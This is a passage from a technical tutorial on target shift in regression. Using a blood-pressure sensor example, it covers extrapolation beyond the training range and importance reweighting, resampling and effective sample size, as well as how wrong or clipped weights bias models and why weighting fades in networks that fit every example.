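The weight w(y) is the deployment density divided by the training density, so it has no finite value where the training density is zero but the deployment density is not. The method in *Continuous Target Shift Adaptation in Supervised Learning* (Nguyen, du Plessis and Sugiyama, 2015) requires the weight to be finite for every outcome. A larger weight can make the few training examples that show what the input looks like at a rare outcome count for more, but an outcome absent from training has no examples to reweight.

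In the running example, every pressure has a nonzero density in the training population, because a normal distribution never reaches zero. A real sample can still be missing the rare pressures. About 4 in 10,000 people in the training population have an SBP above 170, compared with 670 in 10,000 at the clinic, so a training set of 1,000 patients has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing no one above 170. The weight at 200 is about 12,500, which is finite but of little practical use, and weights that vary this much make any weighted fit unstable.

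It therefore helps developers to count the training patients in each part of the range that deployment will cover, because a histogram with a few training pressures above 165 looks much like one with none. Reweighting can help only in parts of the range that contain training patients. Above the highest training pressure, the model extrapolates according to its functional form.

### What models predict beyond the training range

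A regression tree splits the inputs into boxes with a series of yes-or-no questions. As *Buffer-Parameterized Machine Learning Surrogate Models for Cross-Technology Signal Integrity Analysis and Optimization* (2026) describes, the tree then predicts the mean outcome of the training cases in each box, and a random forest averages many such trees. An average of training outcomes cannot exceed the largest of them, so if nobody in the training data has an SBP above 140, the forest cannot predict one above 140, however extreme the pulse wave.

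Gradient boosting also uses trees, but each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs. The sum can fall somewhat outside the training range, but beyond the last split every tree gives a constant, so the sum is constant too. In *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, was the strongest model for some quantities but had R² values of −12.46 and −113.44 on two others. A negative R² means the model did worse than predicting the test-set average for every case. The study attributes the failure to one exceptional day in the test data, when an input reached 15.3 after a training maximum of 7.5. One day is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates how a model can look excellent until an input goes beyond its training range.

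The same study recommends neural networks where extreme events are likely. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. A network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces continue in a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin once the inputs leave the range of the training data. In the paper's experiments, such networks extrapolated linear relations well.

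Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that ReLU networks fail on curves outside the training range because a straight piece cannot follow a relation that bends, so the error grows with distance from the data. In their tests, a network built from GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, also diverged on both sides of the range. Sparse data also increase the error inside the range. When they fitted x² with a network of twelve units, going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error about eightfold, mostly because the network could better place the points where its slope changes. The tail of a blood-pressure dataset, with a handful of patients spread over 30 mmHg, resembles the case with 5 points.

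A ReLU network's predictions therefore have no upper limit, but extending them in a straight line helps only if the slope is right. In the running example, if a network learned the training rule, its prediction would keep rising by 0.5 per unit of reading. At a reading of 220 it would predict 170, while the best rule for the clinic gives 191, and the gap widens as the readings rise.

Kernel methods predict from similarity to training cases. The regression model that Nguyen and colleagues use is a sum of bell-shaped curves, one centred on each training input. Far from all the training inputs, every curve is close to zero, so the prediction is too. An SBP of zero is absurd, but if the developer subtracts the training mean before fitting and adds it back afterwards, the prediction falls back to the training mean instead. Nadaraya–Watson regression, another kernel method, takes a weighted average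 of the training outcomes, with more weight on the nearest cases. If the weights are non-negative, its predictions, like a forest's, cannot exceed the highest training outcome.

Large networks trained on images and text often fall back to predicting a constant too. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on 8 datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. The more unfamiliar the inputs, the closer the predictions came to the constant that minimises the training loss, which under squared error is the training mean. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

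This need not conflict with the straight-line result, because the two concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. The theorem describes an input that moves ever further in one direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the character of the input. A model might extrapolate linearly for a pulse wave that is just a steeper version of familiar ones, but predict closer to the training mean for one from a badly fitted sensor. This is a guess, since neither study used pulse signals.

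A patient with an extreme outcome doesn't always produce an extreme input. In the running example, a patient at 170 whose sensor reads 145 looks like many training patients, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate. It still shrinks the prediction because patients with different outcomes can produce the same reading. Unfamiliar outcomes reliably come with unfamiliar inputs only when the signal is strong.

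### Tests on materials and molecules

Chemists care about extrapolation because they usually want a substance with a better property than any they have measured. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) set up 12 prediction tasks on solid materials and 4 on molecules, with between about 300 and 14,000 examples each. For each task, they held out the 5% of examples with the highest values, set aside a random 5% of the rest to measure error within the training range, and trained on what was left.

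One of their datasets covered the bulk modulus, which measures how hard a solid is to compress, for 2,740 materials. The table shows each method's mean absolute error in gigapascals and the share of held-out extremes it correctly predicted to lie beyond the training range.

| Method | Error within the range | Error above the range | Extremes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a penalised linear model) | 15.4 | 74.0 | 12% |
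| MODNet (neural network) | 15.1 | 93.1 | 1% |
| CrabNet (neural network) | 8.0 | 59.3 | 20% |
| Bilinear transduction | 13.1 | 47.4 | 34% |

The three standard methods had errors about five to seven times larger above the training range than within it. In Segal and colleagues' plots, these methods hardly ever predict a value above the training maximum, for solids or for molecules. Bilinear transduction, the method they propose, predicts a new material's value from a training material and the difference between the two. If swapping one element for its neighbour in the periodic table raised the modulus in one pair of materials, the model can apply a similar change to another pair, and so predict a value above the training maximum.

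Even so, the method missed two-thirds of the extremes for bulk modulus, and its error within the training range was larger than CrabNet's. For the yield strength of steels, with only 312 examples, none of the four methods recognised any extremes. Segal and colleagues caution that the theory behind the method covers unfamiliar inputs and may not fully apply to unfamiliar outcomes.

*BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found a similar result with both tails held out. It tested 15 models on 10 molecular properties. For each property, the team estimated how common every value was and held out the molecules with the rarest values, a tenth of the data for eight of the properties. The best model's average error on these was about three times its error on ordinary molecules. For models that did badly, plots of predictions against true values tended to be S-shaped, following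 the true values in the middle and flattening near the edges of the training range.

Part of a threefold error ratio could arise without a failure to extrapolate. Even with no shift, the conditional mean in the running example has an RMSE of 10.6 overall and 26.1 for patients at 170. This matters less for BOOM than for blood pressure, because BOOM's ten properties come from quantum-chemical calculations on known structures, so a full description of the molecule nearly determines them. Most of the flattening in BOOM probably comes from missing examples rather than noise.

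The results fit that reading fairly well. On some properties, such as density and heat capacity, some models did nearly as well on the held-out molecules as on ordinary ones. No model did well on any of four properties that depend on the arrangement of electrons, and Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the models' inputs describe that arrangement too poorly. Pretraining on large collections of molecules, a common way to improve chemical models, cut the error on ordinary molecules by 12% to 35% in three models but hardly changed their average error on the extremes.

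An experiment by Antoniuk and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the missing outcomes, because the test molecules stayed the same throughout. They set aside 5,000 extreme molecules for testing and added up to 5,000 others to the training set of one model, Chemprop. Chemprop's error on the test molecules fell for seven of the eight properties, and adding about 4% more data was enough for a sizeable improvement. The exception was the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread. Chemprop represents a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, which the researchers think lacks the three-dimensional electronic structure needed to predict the dipole moment.

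## Reweighting and resampling to match a deployment population

Antoniuk and colleagues added extreme molecules to their training set. A developer who cannot add extreme cases can still weight the few already in the training set more heavily, using the importance weight w(y).

### The weighting identity

Let ℓ be the error of a rule on one case, such as its squared error. The developer wants the average of ℓ over the deployment population but has labelled examples only from the training population. Suppose each training case gets the weight w(x, y) = p_dep(x, y) / p_train(x, y). Then

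E_train[w(x, y) · ℓ] = ∫∫ [p_dep(x, y) / p_train(x, y)] · ℓ · p_train(x, y) dx dy = ∫∫ ℓ · p_dep(x, y) dx dy = E_dep[ℓ].

The training density cancels, so the weighted training average equals the deployment average, provided the training population covers everything that occurs in deployment. The identity holds for any function in place of ℓ. Replacing ℓ with the constant 1 shows that the weights average 1 over the training population, which gives a check on the calculation.

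In this general form the weight depends on a whole pulse recording, and nobody can estimate the density of whole recordings with any accuracy. Target shift removes the difficulty, because p(x | y) cancels:

w(x, y) = [p(x | y) · p_dep(y)] / [p(x | y) · p_train(y)] = p_dep(y) / p_train(y) = w(y).

Two patients with the same SBP therefore get the same weight, no matter how much their pulse waves differ. Under covariate shift, p(y | x) cancels instead, so the weight depends only on x.

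### Older forms of the same weight

Economists used this weight long before it became common in machine learning. A survey of how people travel to work might interview passengers at stations and drivers at car parks, because a random sample would contain too few train passengers. *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* (Hosek, 1979) describes such designs, in which a person's chance of entering the sample depends on their choice. Since the choice is the outcome, researchers who use choice-based sampling create a target shift on purpose.

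*The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977) introduced the standard correction, which weights each person by the population share of the choice they made, divided by that choice's share of the sample. This ratio is w(y) for an outcome with a few possible values. According to the manual for the choicer software package, *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, the method needs a correct model of how people choose, correct population shares, and a sample in which every choice occurs.

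Survey statisticians derive the weight from the probability of selection, a method called inverse probability weighting. If a person with outcome y enters the training set with probability π(y), then p_train(y) is proportional to π(y) · p_dep(y), and w(y) is proportional to 1/π(y). Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied the idea to covariate shift in a 2000 paper, and Kimura and Hino trace importance-weighted training in machine learning to that paper.

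### Weighting a training set step by step

Suppose the hypertension clinic already knows the distribution of its patients' blood pressures, say from years of cuff readings. (Estimating this distribution from pulse recordings alone is a separate problem.) The developer then proceeds as follows.

1. Estimate the training distribution of the outcome. A histogram will do, or a smoothed density, which places a small bell curve on each patient's SBP and adds the curves up.
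2. Put the clinic's distribution on the same bins, or smooth it in the same way.
3. Divide the clinic's value by the training value at each patient's SBP. The result is that patient's weight w_i.
4. Divide all the weights by their average, so that they average 1.
5. Fit the model by minimising the weighted error, (1/n) Σ w_i (y_i − f(x_i))².

The table shows the first four steps for 1,000 training patients from the running example, whose pressures have mean 120 mmHg and SD 15. Pressures at the clinic have mean 140 and SD 20.

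| SBP | Training patients | Share of clinic patients | Weight per patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 110 | 253 | 7% | 0.28 | 7% |
| 110–130 | 495 | 24% | 0.52 | 26% |
| 130–150 | 230 | 38% | 1.8 | 41% |
| 150–170 | 22 | 24% | 11.8 | 26% |
| Above 170 | 0 | 7% | none | 0% |

The 22 patients with pressures between 150 and 170 make up 2% of the training set but have 26% of the weight. Nobody in the training set has a pressure above 170, so the 7% of clinic patients in that range are not represented, and the fourth step spreads their share of the weight over everyone else.

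With wide bins, the histogram gives every patient between 150 and 170 mmHg the same weight, although the exact weight rises from 5 to 63 over that range. Narrow bins follow the true weight more closely but contain fewer patients. Feng and Tian (2024) warn in their course slides on covariate shift, *Lecture 3*, that dividing by an estimated density can inflate errors in the numerator. If the clinic misjudges the share of its patients in a bin by one percentage point, the weight before normalisation changes by 0.02 in the 110–130 mmHg bin but by 0.45 in the 150–170 bin.

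The fourth step, normalising the weights, matters most for models with a penalty on large coefficients, because doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the penalty. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) notes that normalised weights no longer give an exactly unbiased estimate of the deployment error. It also proves that they are close to the unnormalised weights, with high probability in a large sample, if the average squared weight is finite.

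The developer should weight the validation error too. A weighted average of the squared errors on held-out training patients estimates the model's error in the clinic, which the unweighted average understates in the running example. Kimura and Hino call this technique importance-weighted cross-validation and show that it is almost unbiased under covariate shift. The identity above gives the same result for target shift. The estimate can still be poor in any one sample, particularly if few held-out patients have high pressures.

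### Resampling instead of reweighting

The developer can also resample the training set instead of weighting the errors. Drawing 1,000 patients with replacement, each with a probability proportional to w_i, gives a sample whose pressures are distributed roughly as in the clinic. An unweighted fit to this sample minimises, on average, the same quantity as the weighted fit.

In the table's example, the 22 patients between 150 and 170 would supply about 259 of the 1,000 draws, or about 12 copies each. About three-quarters of the patients below 110 would not appear. The copies contain no new information, so a flexible model can memorise those 22 pulse waves just as it can when each has a weight of 11.8. If the developer resamples before setting the validation patients aside, copies of the same patient will end up in both the training and validation sets and make the model look better than it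 is.

Rejection sampling avoids duplicates by keeping each patient with probability w_i / M, where M is the largest weight, and discarding the rest. Cortes and colleagues point out that this takes M draws on average for each one kept. In the example, it would keep about 85 of 1,000 patients.

For a model that can be fitted exactly, such as a least-squares line, weighting is better than resampling, which only adds randomness from the draw. Neural networks, however, are trained in many small steps, each based on the error of a few examples (a minibatch), so a rare example with a large weight makes some of those steps very large.

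*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) illustrates this with a model that has one parameter, θ. Group 1 makes up 40% of the population but 90% of the training data, and its error is lowest at θ = −1. Group 2 makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the training data, and its error is lowest at θ = 1, which is also the best value overall. Each group's examples change θ only when θ is on that group's side of zero.

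With reweighting, a group 2 example has a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, each such example moves θ by 0.5 × 6 = 3 times its distance from 1, which overshoots and doubles the distance. Starting from 1.1, θ goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2. That puts it on group 1's side, where the weights are only 0.44, and it settles at −1, the wrong answer. With resampling, group 2 examples are drawn six times as often and have a weight of 1, so each one halves the distance to 1.

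The size of this effect follows from their formulas for the variance of the steps. If examples from both groups have gradients of equal size, the average squared step is 0.4²/0.9 + 0.6²/0.1 = 3.8 times as large with reweighting as with resampling. That sum is also the average squared weight, which determines the effective sample size after weighting.

A smaller learning rate prevents the overshoot in this example. An and colleagues argue that reweighting can still favour the wrong answer at small learning rates if group 2 is rare enough, though their proof covers simplified error functions. They also trained a small neural network on California house prices, keeping only 11,767 areas with median values below $200,000 and 1,726 with values above $400,000, and treating the two groups as equally common in the population. Over ten runs, reweighting cut the mean squared error by 10% to 13% compared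 with no correction, and resampling cut it by 23%. These results come from one network and one training recipe, but resampling is so easy to try that a developer training a network should probably start with it.

### Effective sample size

Whichever method the developer uses, a few patients end up standing in for many. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, measures the loss by considering a weighted average of independent outcomes that all have variance σ². With fixed weights, the variance of the average is σ² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². An unweighted average of n_e outcomes has variance σ²/n_e. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

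n_e = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single example has all the weight. For the 1,000 patients in the table, it is about 254.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that as the sample grows, the share n_e/n approaches 1 / E_train[w²] when the weights average 1, a limit that depends only on the two populations. They also show that a smaller share loosens the guarantee on how well a weighted model will do in deployment, and that under covariate shift extra inputs can never raise the share. Weights that depend on a long list of pulse features can therefore leave a small effective sample. Under target shift the weights depend only on the outcome, so adding features doesn't lower the share.

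For two normal distributions the average squared weight has an exact formula. With training SD s0, deployment SD s1 and a difference d between the means,

E_train[w²] = s0² / (s1 √(2s0² − s1²)) · exp(d² / (2s0² − s1²)).

| Training mean, SD | Deployment mean, SD | Average squared weight | Share of the sample left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 15 | 130, 15 | 1.56 | 64% |
| 120, 15 | 140, 15 | 5.92 | 17% |
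| 120, 15 | 120, 20 | 1.59 | 63% |
| 120, 15 | 140, 20 | 4,743 | 0.02% |
| 140, 20 | 120, 15 | 2.23 | 45% |

The fourth row is the running example. A shift of 20 mmHg alone leaves 17% of the sample, and a wider SD alone leaves 63%, but together they leave one patient in about 4,700. This happens because d² in the exponent is divided by 2s0² − s1², which is 225 when both SDs are 15 but only 50 when the deployment SD is 20. The divisor reaches zero at a deployment SD of 15√2, or about 21.2, where the average squared weight becomes infinite.

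The last row swaps the two populations. A developer who trains on the clinic's patients and deploys in the general population keeps 45% of the sample, and no weight exceeds 4.2. Reweighting from a narrow range to a wide one is therefore much harder than the reverse. A team that can choose its training patients should recruit across a wider range than it expects to encounter, then reweight to match the deployment population. Owen similarly advises against sampling from a light-tailed distribution in simulations.

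Cortes and colleagues tested how the spread of the training data affects reweighting by training a simple classifier on data whose SD was either 0.3 or 0.75 times the SD in deployment. The average squared weight is finite only if this ratio is above about 0.71. At 0.75 the error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew, but at 0.3, even after 5,000 training examples, it was still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

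### How far to trust the number

The formula does give an effective sample size of 0.02% of the training set, but this is misleading for a real clinic. Most of the average squared weight in the running example comes from pressures around 300 mmHg, which is 12 SDs above the training mean and far higher than a clinic records. If nobody in either population had an SBP above 180 mmHg, the effective sample size would be about 9% of the training set.

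A finite sample has the opposite problem, because its effective sample size can be misleadingly high if it lacks patients with very large weights. For 1,000 training patients at evenly spaced quantiles of the normal distribution, the highest pressure is about 169, and the effective sample size with exact weights is about 130. Adding one patient at 180, with a weight of about 300, reduces it to 16.

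Owen describes an extreme case from a simulation meant to estimate how often a ten-task software project, planned to take 15 days, would take more than 70. The sampling scheme made every task four times as long on average and weighted the results to compensate. The 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one project had 43% of the weight. Owen solved this by lengthening only the four tasks that most affected the finishing date. A developer with a fixed set of patients can't redesign the sampling like this.

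The formula also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes being averaged, which Owen considers doubtful in importance sampling generally. Under target shift the assumption is false, because the weight is a function of the outcome. The patients with the largest weights also have the largest prediction errors, so a weighted fit is probably noisier than n_e suggests.

How much a smaller effective sample size matters depends on the model. As a rough rule, fitting k coefficients to n_e examples adds k/n_e times the noise variance to the mean squared error. In the clinic the noise variance is 144, and weighting can reduce the trained model's mean squared error by at most 112. Fitting a straight line, which has two coefficients, adds only about 2 when the effective sample size is 130, and 18 when it is 16. Fitting a model with 50 coefficients would add about 55 when the effective sample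 size is 130. Weighting is therefore likely to help with a simple recalibration of a sensor even when the effective sample size is small, but it is much riskier for a large network.

### Clipping, flattening and flooring

Most remedies for large weights make them less extreme. This makes the fit more stable, but it fits the model to a population somewhere between the training patients and the clinic's.

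Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. In the running example, a limit of 10 affects only patients above 156 mmHg and raises the effective sample size from 0.02% to 31% of the actual sample. But these are the patients the weighting is meant to help. They make up 0.8% of the training population and 21% of the clinic's, and after clipping they carry 9% of the total weight.

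Cortes and colleagues tried clipping in their experiment with a ratio of 0.75. It made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, which made performance worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are real than when they come from estimation error. Their alternative groups the weights into quantiles and gives every example in a group the group's average weight. Using one group is the same as not weighting, and using as many groups as examples is the same as full weighting. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with the full weights. The histogram in the table above does something similar, which is why its effective sample size is 254 rather than 130.

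Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, an idea that Kimura and Hino also credit to Shimodaira. When the training and deployment populations are both normal, weighting by w(y)^λ is exactly equivalent to training for another normal population between them. The table shows the effect for the running example. The last two columns assume unlimited data, so they include the bias from flattening but no sampling noise.

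| λ | Population the fit aims at (mean, SD) | Share of the sample left | Average prediction at 170 | Clinic RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 120, 15 | 100% | 145 | 16.0 |
| 0.25 | 123, 15.9 | 94% | 148 | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 127, 17.0 | 70% | 151 | 13.4 |
| 0.75 | 133, 18.3 | 22% | 155 | 12.4 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 140, 20 | 0.02% | 159 | 12.0 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.75 removes 3.6 of the 4.0 mmHg of avoidable error and leaves more than a fifth of the sample. Raising it to 1 removes the other 0.4 but leaves almost none of the sample. Patients at 170 gain more from this last step, about 4 mmHg, so the best λ depends on whether the developer cares more about the average patient or those at the top of the range. Weighted cross-validation can help choose λ, but its estimate depends on the same few heavily weighted patients.

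Relative weights divide by a mixture of the two densities instead of the training density alone:

p_dep(y) / [(1 − α) p_train(y) + α p_dep(y)].

Relative weights cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the weight at 170 falls from 63 to 8.7 and the weight at 200 falls from about 12,500 to just under 10. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses relative weights as an intermediate step because a bounded quantity is easier to estimate. The method clips the estimate, converts it back into an ordinary weight, and sets the clipping limit according to the amount of unlabelled data. The paper proves near-optimal error rates under covariate shift, so clipping need not leave a permanent bias if the limit rises as data accumulate.

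A developer can also create a real mixture by recruiting some labelled patients from the clinic. Owen describes the equivalent in simulation, a "defensive mixture", in which a fixed share of the draws comes from the distribution of interest. If a tenth of the training patients came from the clinic, no weight would exceed 10, and 1,000 patients would give an effective sample size of about 340. That is more than the 100 clinic patients, so the other 900 would still contribute. This compares well with clipping or flattening the weights on the original data, because the weights remain correct.

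Flooring sets a minimum on either the weights or the training density. A floor on the weights keeps common patients from losing too much influence. In the running example the weights never fall below 0.24, and a floor of 0.5 would mostly raise the weights of patients below 122 mmHg, which would pull the fit back towards the training population. A floor on the training density, applied before the division, limits the largest weights and so works like clipping. Feng and Tian present a harsher rule, which sets the weight to zero wherever too small a share of the training data lies nearby. This protects against extreme estimates, but here it would discard the patients with the highest pressures.

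### How quickly the error falls with more data

Gogolashvili proves how fast weighted kernel ridge regression improves under target shift when the weights are exactly right. If no weight exceeds W, the error is at most a constant times

(W/n)^(r/(2r+s)),

apart from a factor for the required level of confidence. The error here is the root-mean-square gap, over deployment inputs, between the fitted rule and the best rule that the method can represent. The number of training examples is n. The number r, between ½ and 1, measures how smooth that best rule is, and a larger r means a smoother rule. The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how complex the method is on the deployment inputs, and a smaller s means a simpler one. With r = ½ and s = ½, for example, the exponent is 1/3, and halving the error takes eight times as many patients.

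The exponent is the same as without shift. The shift enters only through W, which divides the sample size, so a tenfold larger W requires ten times as many patients for the same error bound. A matching lower bound shows that, in general, no method can achieve a better rate from the same training examples. For some pair of populations that meets the same conditions, every method has a worst-case expected error of at least a constant times the same expression.

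This guarantee doesn't cover the running example because the example's weights have no upper limit. If nobody had an SBP above 180, W would be about 310, and 10,000 training patients would count as only 32 in the bound, although their effective sample size would be about 860. The bound is much more pessimistic because it treats the largest weight as if it could apply anywhere, while the effective sample size accounts for how rarely that weight occurs.

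Gogolashvili also ran a small simulation in which even the effective sample size was too pessimistic. The 200 training outcomes had mean 0 and SD 0.5, and the deployment outcomes had mean 1.5 and SD 0.3. By the formula for normal distributions, the effective sample size is about 0.3% of the training sample, or less than one example. Yet over 200 repetitions the weighted fit had a clearly lower mean squared error than the unweighted one. The unweighted model was so far off for outcomes three SDs above its training mean that even a noisy correction improved its predictions.

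## Wrong weights and flexible models

The weights were exactly right in that simulation and in every result so far. A real developer must estimate the clinic's pressures from old records or a small survey, so the weights will be somewhat wrong, and many developers use none at all. Gogolashvili proves that under target shift the resulting error does not go away as the model becomes more flexible. But Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights made almost no difference to neural networks, which are very flexible, once training had run long enough. If both results are right, some models will keep this error even when the weights are correct.

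### What a model learns from the wrong weights

If the developer uses weights v(y) instead of the correct w(y), the fit is equivalent, by the weighting identity, to an unweighted fit on a different population, in which the density of each outcome is proportional to v(y) · p_train(y). The model learns the conditional mean for that population.

Gogolashvili describes this population by how it differs from the deployment population. Let η(y) = v(y) / w(y), the factor by which the developer overweights or underweights each outcome. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted rule is

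f(x) = E_dep[η(y) · y | x] / E_dep[η(y) | x].

This is the conditional mean in a tilted version of the deployment population. If the developer gives patients above 160 mmHg half the weight they should have, relative to everyone else, the model predicts as if the clinic had half as many of them. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the predictions, because the constant cancels. Using no weights means setting v(y) = 1, which tilts the clinic's population back to the training population. Clipping, flattening and flooring also produce wrong weights in this sense, though the developer chooses them on purpose.

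The table applies the formula to the running example, in which the clinic's pressures have mean 140 and SD 20. Each row shows the result of using weights chosen for a particular population, given unlimited data.

| Population the weights aim at (mean, SD) | Prediction for a reading of 170 | Clinic RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 140, 20 (correct) | 159 | 12.0 |
| 150, 20 | 163 | 12.5 |
| 130, 20 | 156 | 12.5 |
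| 140, 15 | 155 | 12.5 |
| 140, 30 | 164 | 12.6 |
| 120, 15 (no weights) | 145 | 16.0 |
| 100, 15 | 135 | 23.6 |

Roughly correct weights give most of the benefit. Misjudging the clinic's mean by 10 mmHg moves every prediction by 3.6 mmHg and adds about 0.5 to the RMSE, while leaving out the weights adds 4.0. The last row shows the result for a developer who expects the new patients to have lower pressures than the training patients, when theirs are higher. That developer would have done better with no weights, or with the raw reading, which has an RMSE of 15.0.

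As with missing weights, more data does not fix these errors. Gogolashvili bounds the error of the weighted fit by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the training set grows, at the same rate as with correct weights. The second is four times the distance between the best rule for the tilted population and the best rule for the real population, and it does not depend on the number of patients.

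Gogolashvili adds that this bias vanishes only if the weights are correct. That claim is too strong when the input determines the outcome exactly, as with the error-free sensor, because the best prediction is then the same in every population.

Weights estimated from data are a milder problem, since they improve with more data. Liu and Guo analyse a procedure that estimates the weights from one set of labelled training cases and unlabelled inputs from the deployment population, and fits the regression to a separate set of labelled cases. If the set for the weights is large enough, the regression error falls as fast as it would without any shift. Otherwise, the error in the weights dominates and the regression error falls more slowly.

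When the estimation uses ridge regression and the weight function is as smooth as the theory can exploit, the theoretical guarantee requires the number of cases used to estimate the weights to grow as the square of the number used for the regression. Ignoring constants, 1,000 regression cases would require a million for the weights. A method may do well with far fewer, but Liu and Guo call the condition somewhat stringent because both steps use costly labelled data.

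### Why covariate shift is more forgiving

Under covariate shift, giving an input more weight makes it count for more in the fit but leaves the average outcome at that input unchanged. The function to be fitted is therefore the same under any weighting. The weights matter only if the model is too simple to represent that function, because they then determine where it makes its errors. Gogolashvili explains that a more flexible model can get closer to the function everywhere, so the harm from wrong weights, or from no weights, disappears. Under target shift, wrong weights or no weights give the model the wrong function to fit, and a more flexible model only follows that function more closely.

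The simulation also included a covariate shift for comparison, and for both shifts the models were kernel ridge regressions with polynomials of degree 2 and 3. For covariate shift, the outcome was x³ plus noise with an SD of 0.3, and the cubic model did about as well without weights as with them. For target shift, Gogolashvili drew the outcome first and then set x to the cube root of the outcome plus noise. Here the weights helped both models.

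Bayes' rule shows why the cubic model failed this time. The best predictor is 0.74x³ for the training population and 0.75 + 0.5x³ for the deployment population. A cubic can represent either, but unweighted training with unlimited data leads it to the first. In deployment, that predictor has a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.045 for the second. A polynomial of degree 10 trained the same way would do no better.

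The test was severe because deployment outcomes were centred three training SDs above the training mean. About 84% of deployment outcomes were above 1.2, but a training set of 200 would contain only one or two such outcomes. The need for weights would be less obvious after a smaller shift. The covariate shift was milder, with a change in mean of 1.6 training SDs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the kind of shift from the effect of its size. The more flexible model had four coefficients instead of three, so neither model could come close to fitting 200 noisy points exactly, whereas a large neural network can.

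### Networks that fit every example

Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with 5,000 training images of each. They used 17 sets of class weights, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and they repeated each run from nine random starting points.

Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. By the end, most weight ratios gave results similar to unweighted training. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. (The first figure is based on majority votes of nine networks, which vary less than single networks, so the two are not strictly comparable.) The effect of weighting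 also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, but this took more than 100 epochs, and developers usually train that model for three or four.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a similar result for regression with squared error. When a model fits every training example exactly, the weighted sum of squared errors is zero whatever the weights, so the weights cannot make one perfect fit score better than another. For a linear model with more coefficients than examples, the weights also do not affect which perfect fit training reaches. Each training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, and the weights change only the proportions of that combination. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, only one set of coefficients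 that training can reach in this way fits every example, so weighted and unweighted training both end there.

Zhai and colleagues extend the proof to very wide neural networks trained until they fit the data. The difference between the weighted and unweighted predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. For classification, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, had shown that if a straight line can separate the classes, weights change how quickly a linear model approaches its final boundary, but not where that boundary lies. If the classes overlap, the weights do affect the boundary.

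Recent work supports this account. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the photograph experiment and again found that weighting had an effect early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 of training, but not the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it was learning all four at a similar pace by step 70.

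They explain this with a simplified model trained on squared error, in which the network learns a distinction faster if that distinction accounts for more of the variation in the training labels. With a 10:1 imbalance and no weights, the last distinction takes 3.2 times as long to learn as the first. Suitable weights reduce this to 1.1 times. The finished network is the same with or without the weights.

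### When weights matter

What weights do depends on whether the input determines the outcome and whether the model fits every training example.

| Input determines the outcome? | Model fits every training example? | Effect of weights under target shift |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Little effect in the end, and little need for one |
| Yes | No | They decide where a model that is too simple makes its errors |
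| No | No | They change the predictions, and wrong weights cause lasting bias |
| No | Yes | Little effect in the end, although the predictions are biased |

The photographs belong in the first row because you can nearly always tell from a picture whether the animal is a cat or a dog, so the best answer does not depend on how common dogs are. Byrd and Lipton acknowledge that the weights' lack of effect may be unsurprising in such a case.

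They therefore also ran the experiment with the wrong label on 5% of the training images in each class, so that one in 20 dog pictures was labeled "cat". If cats count more than 19 times as much as dogs, the rule with the lowest weighted error is to label every picture a cat. The weights still had little effect (fourth row), because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

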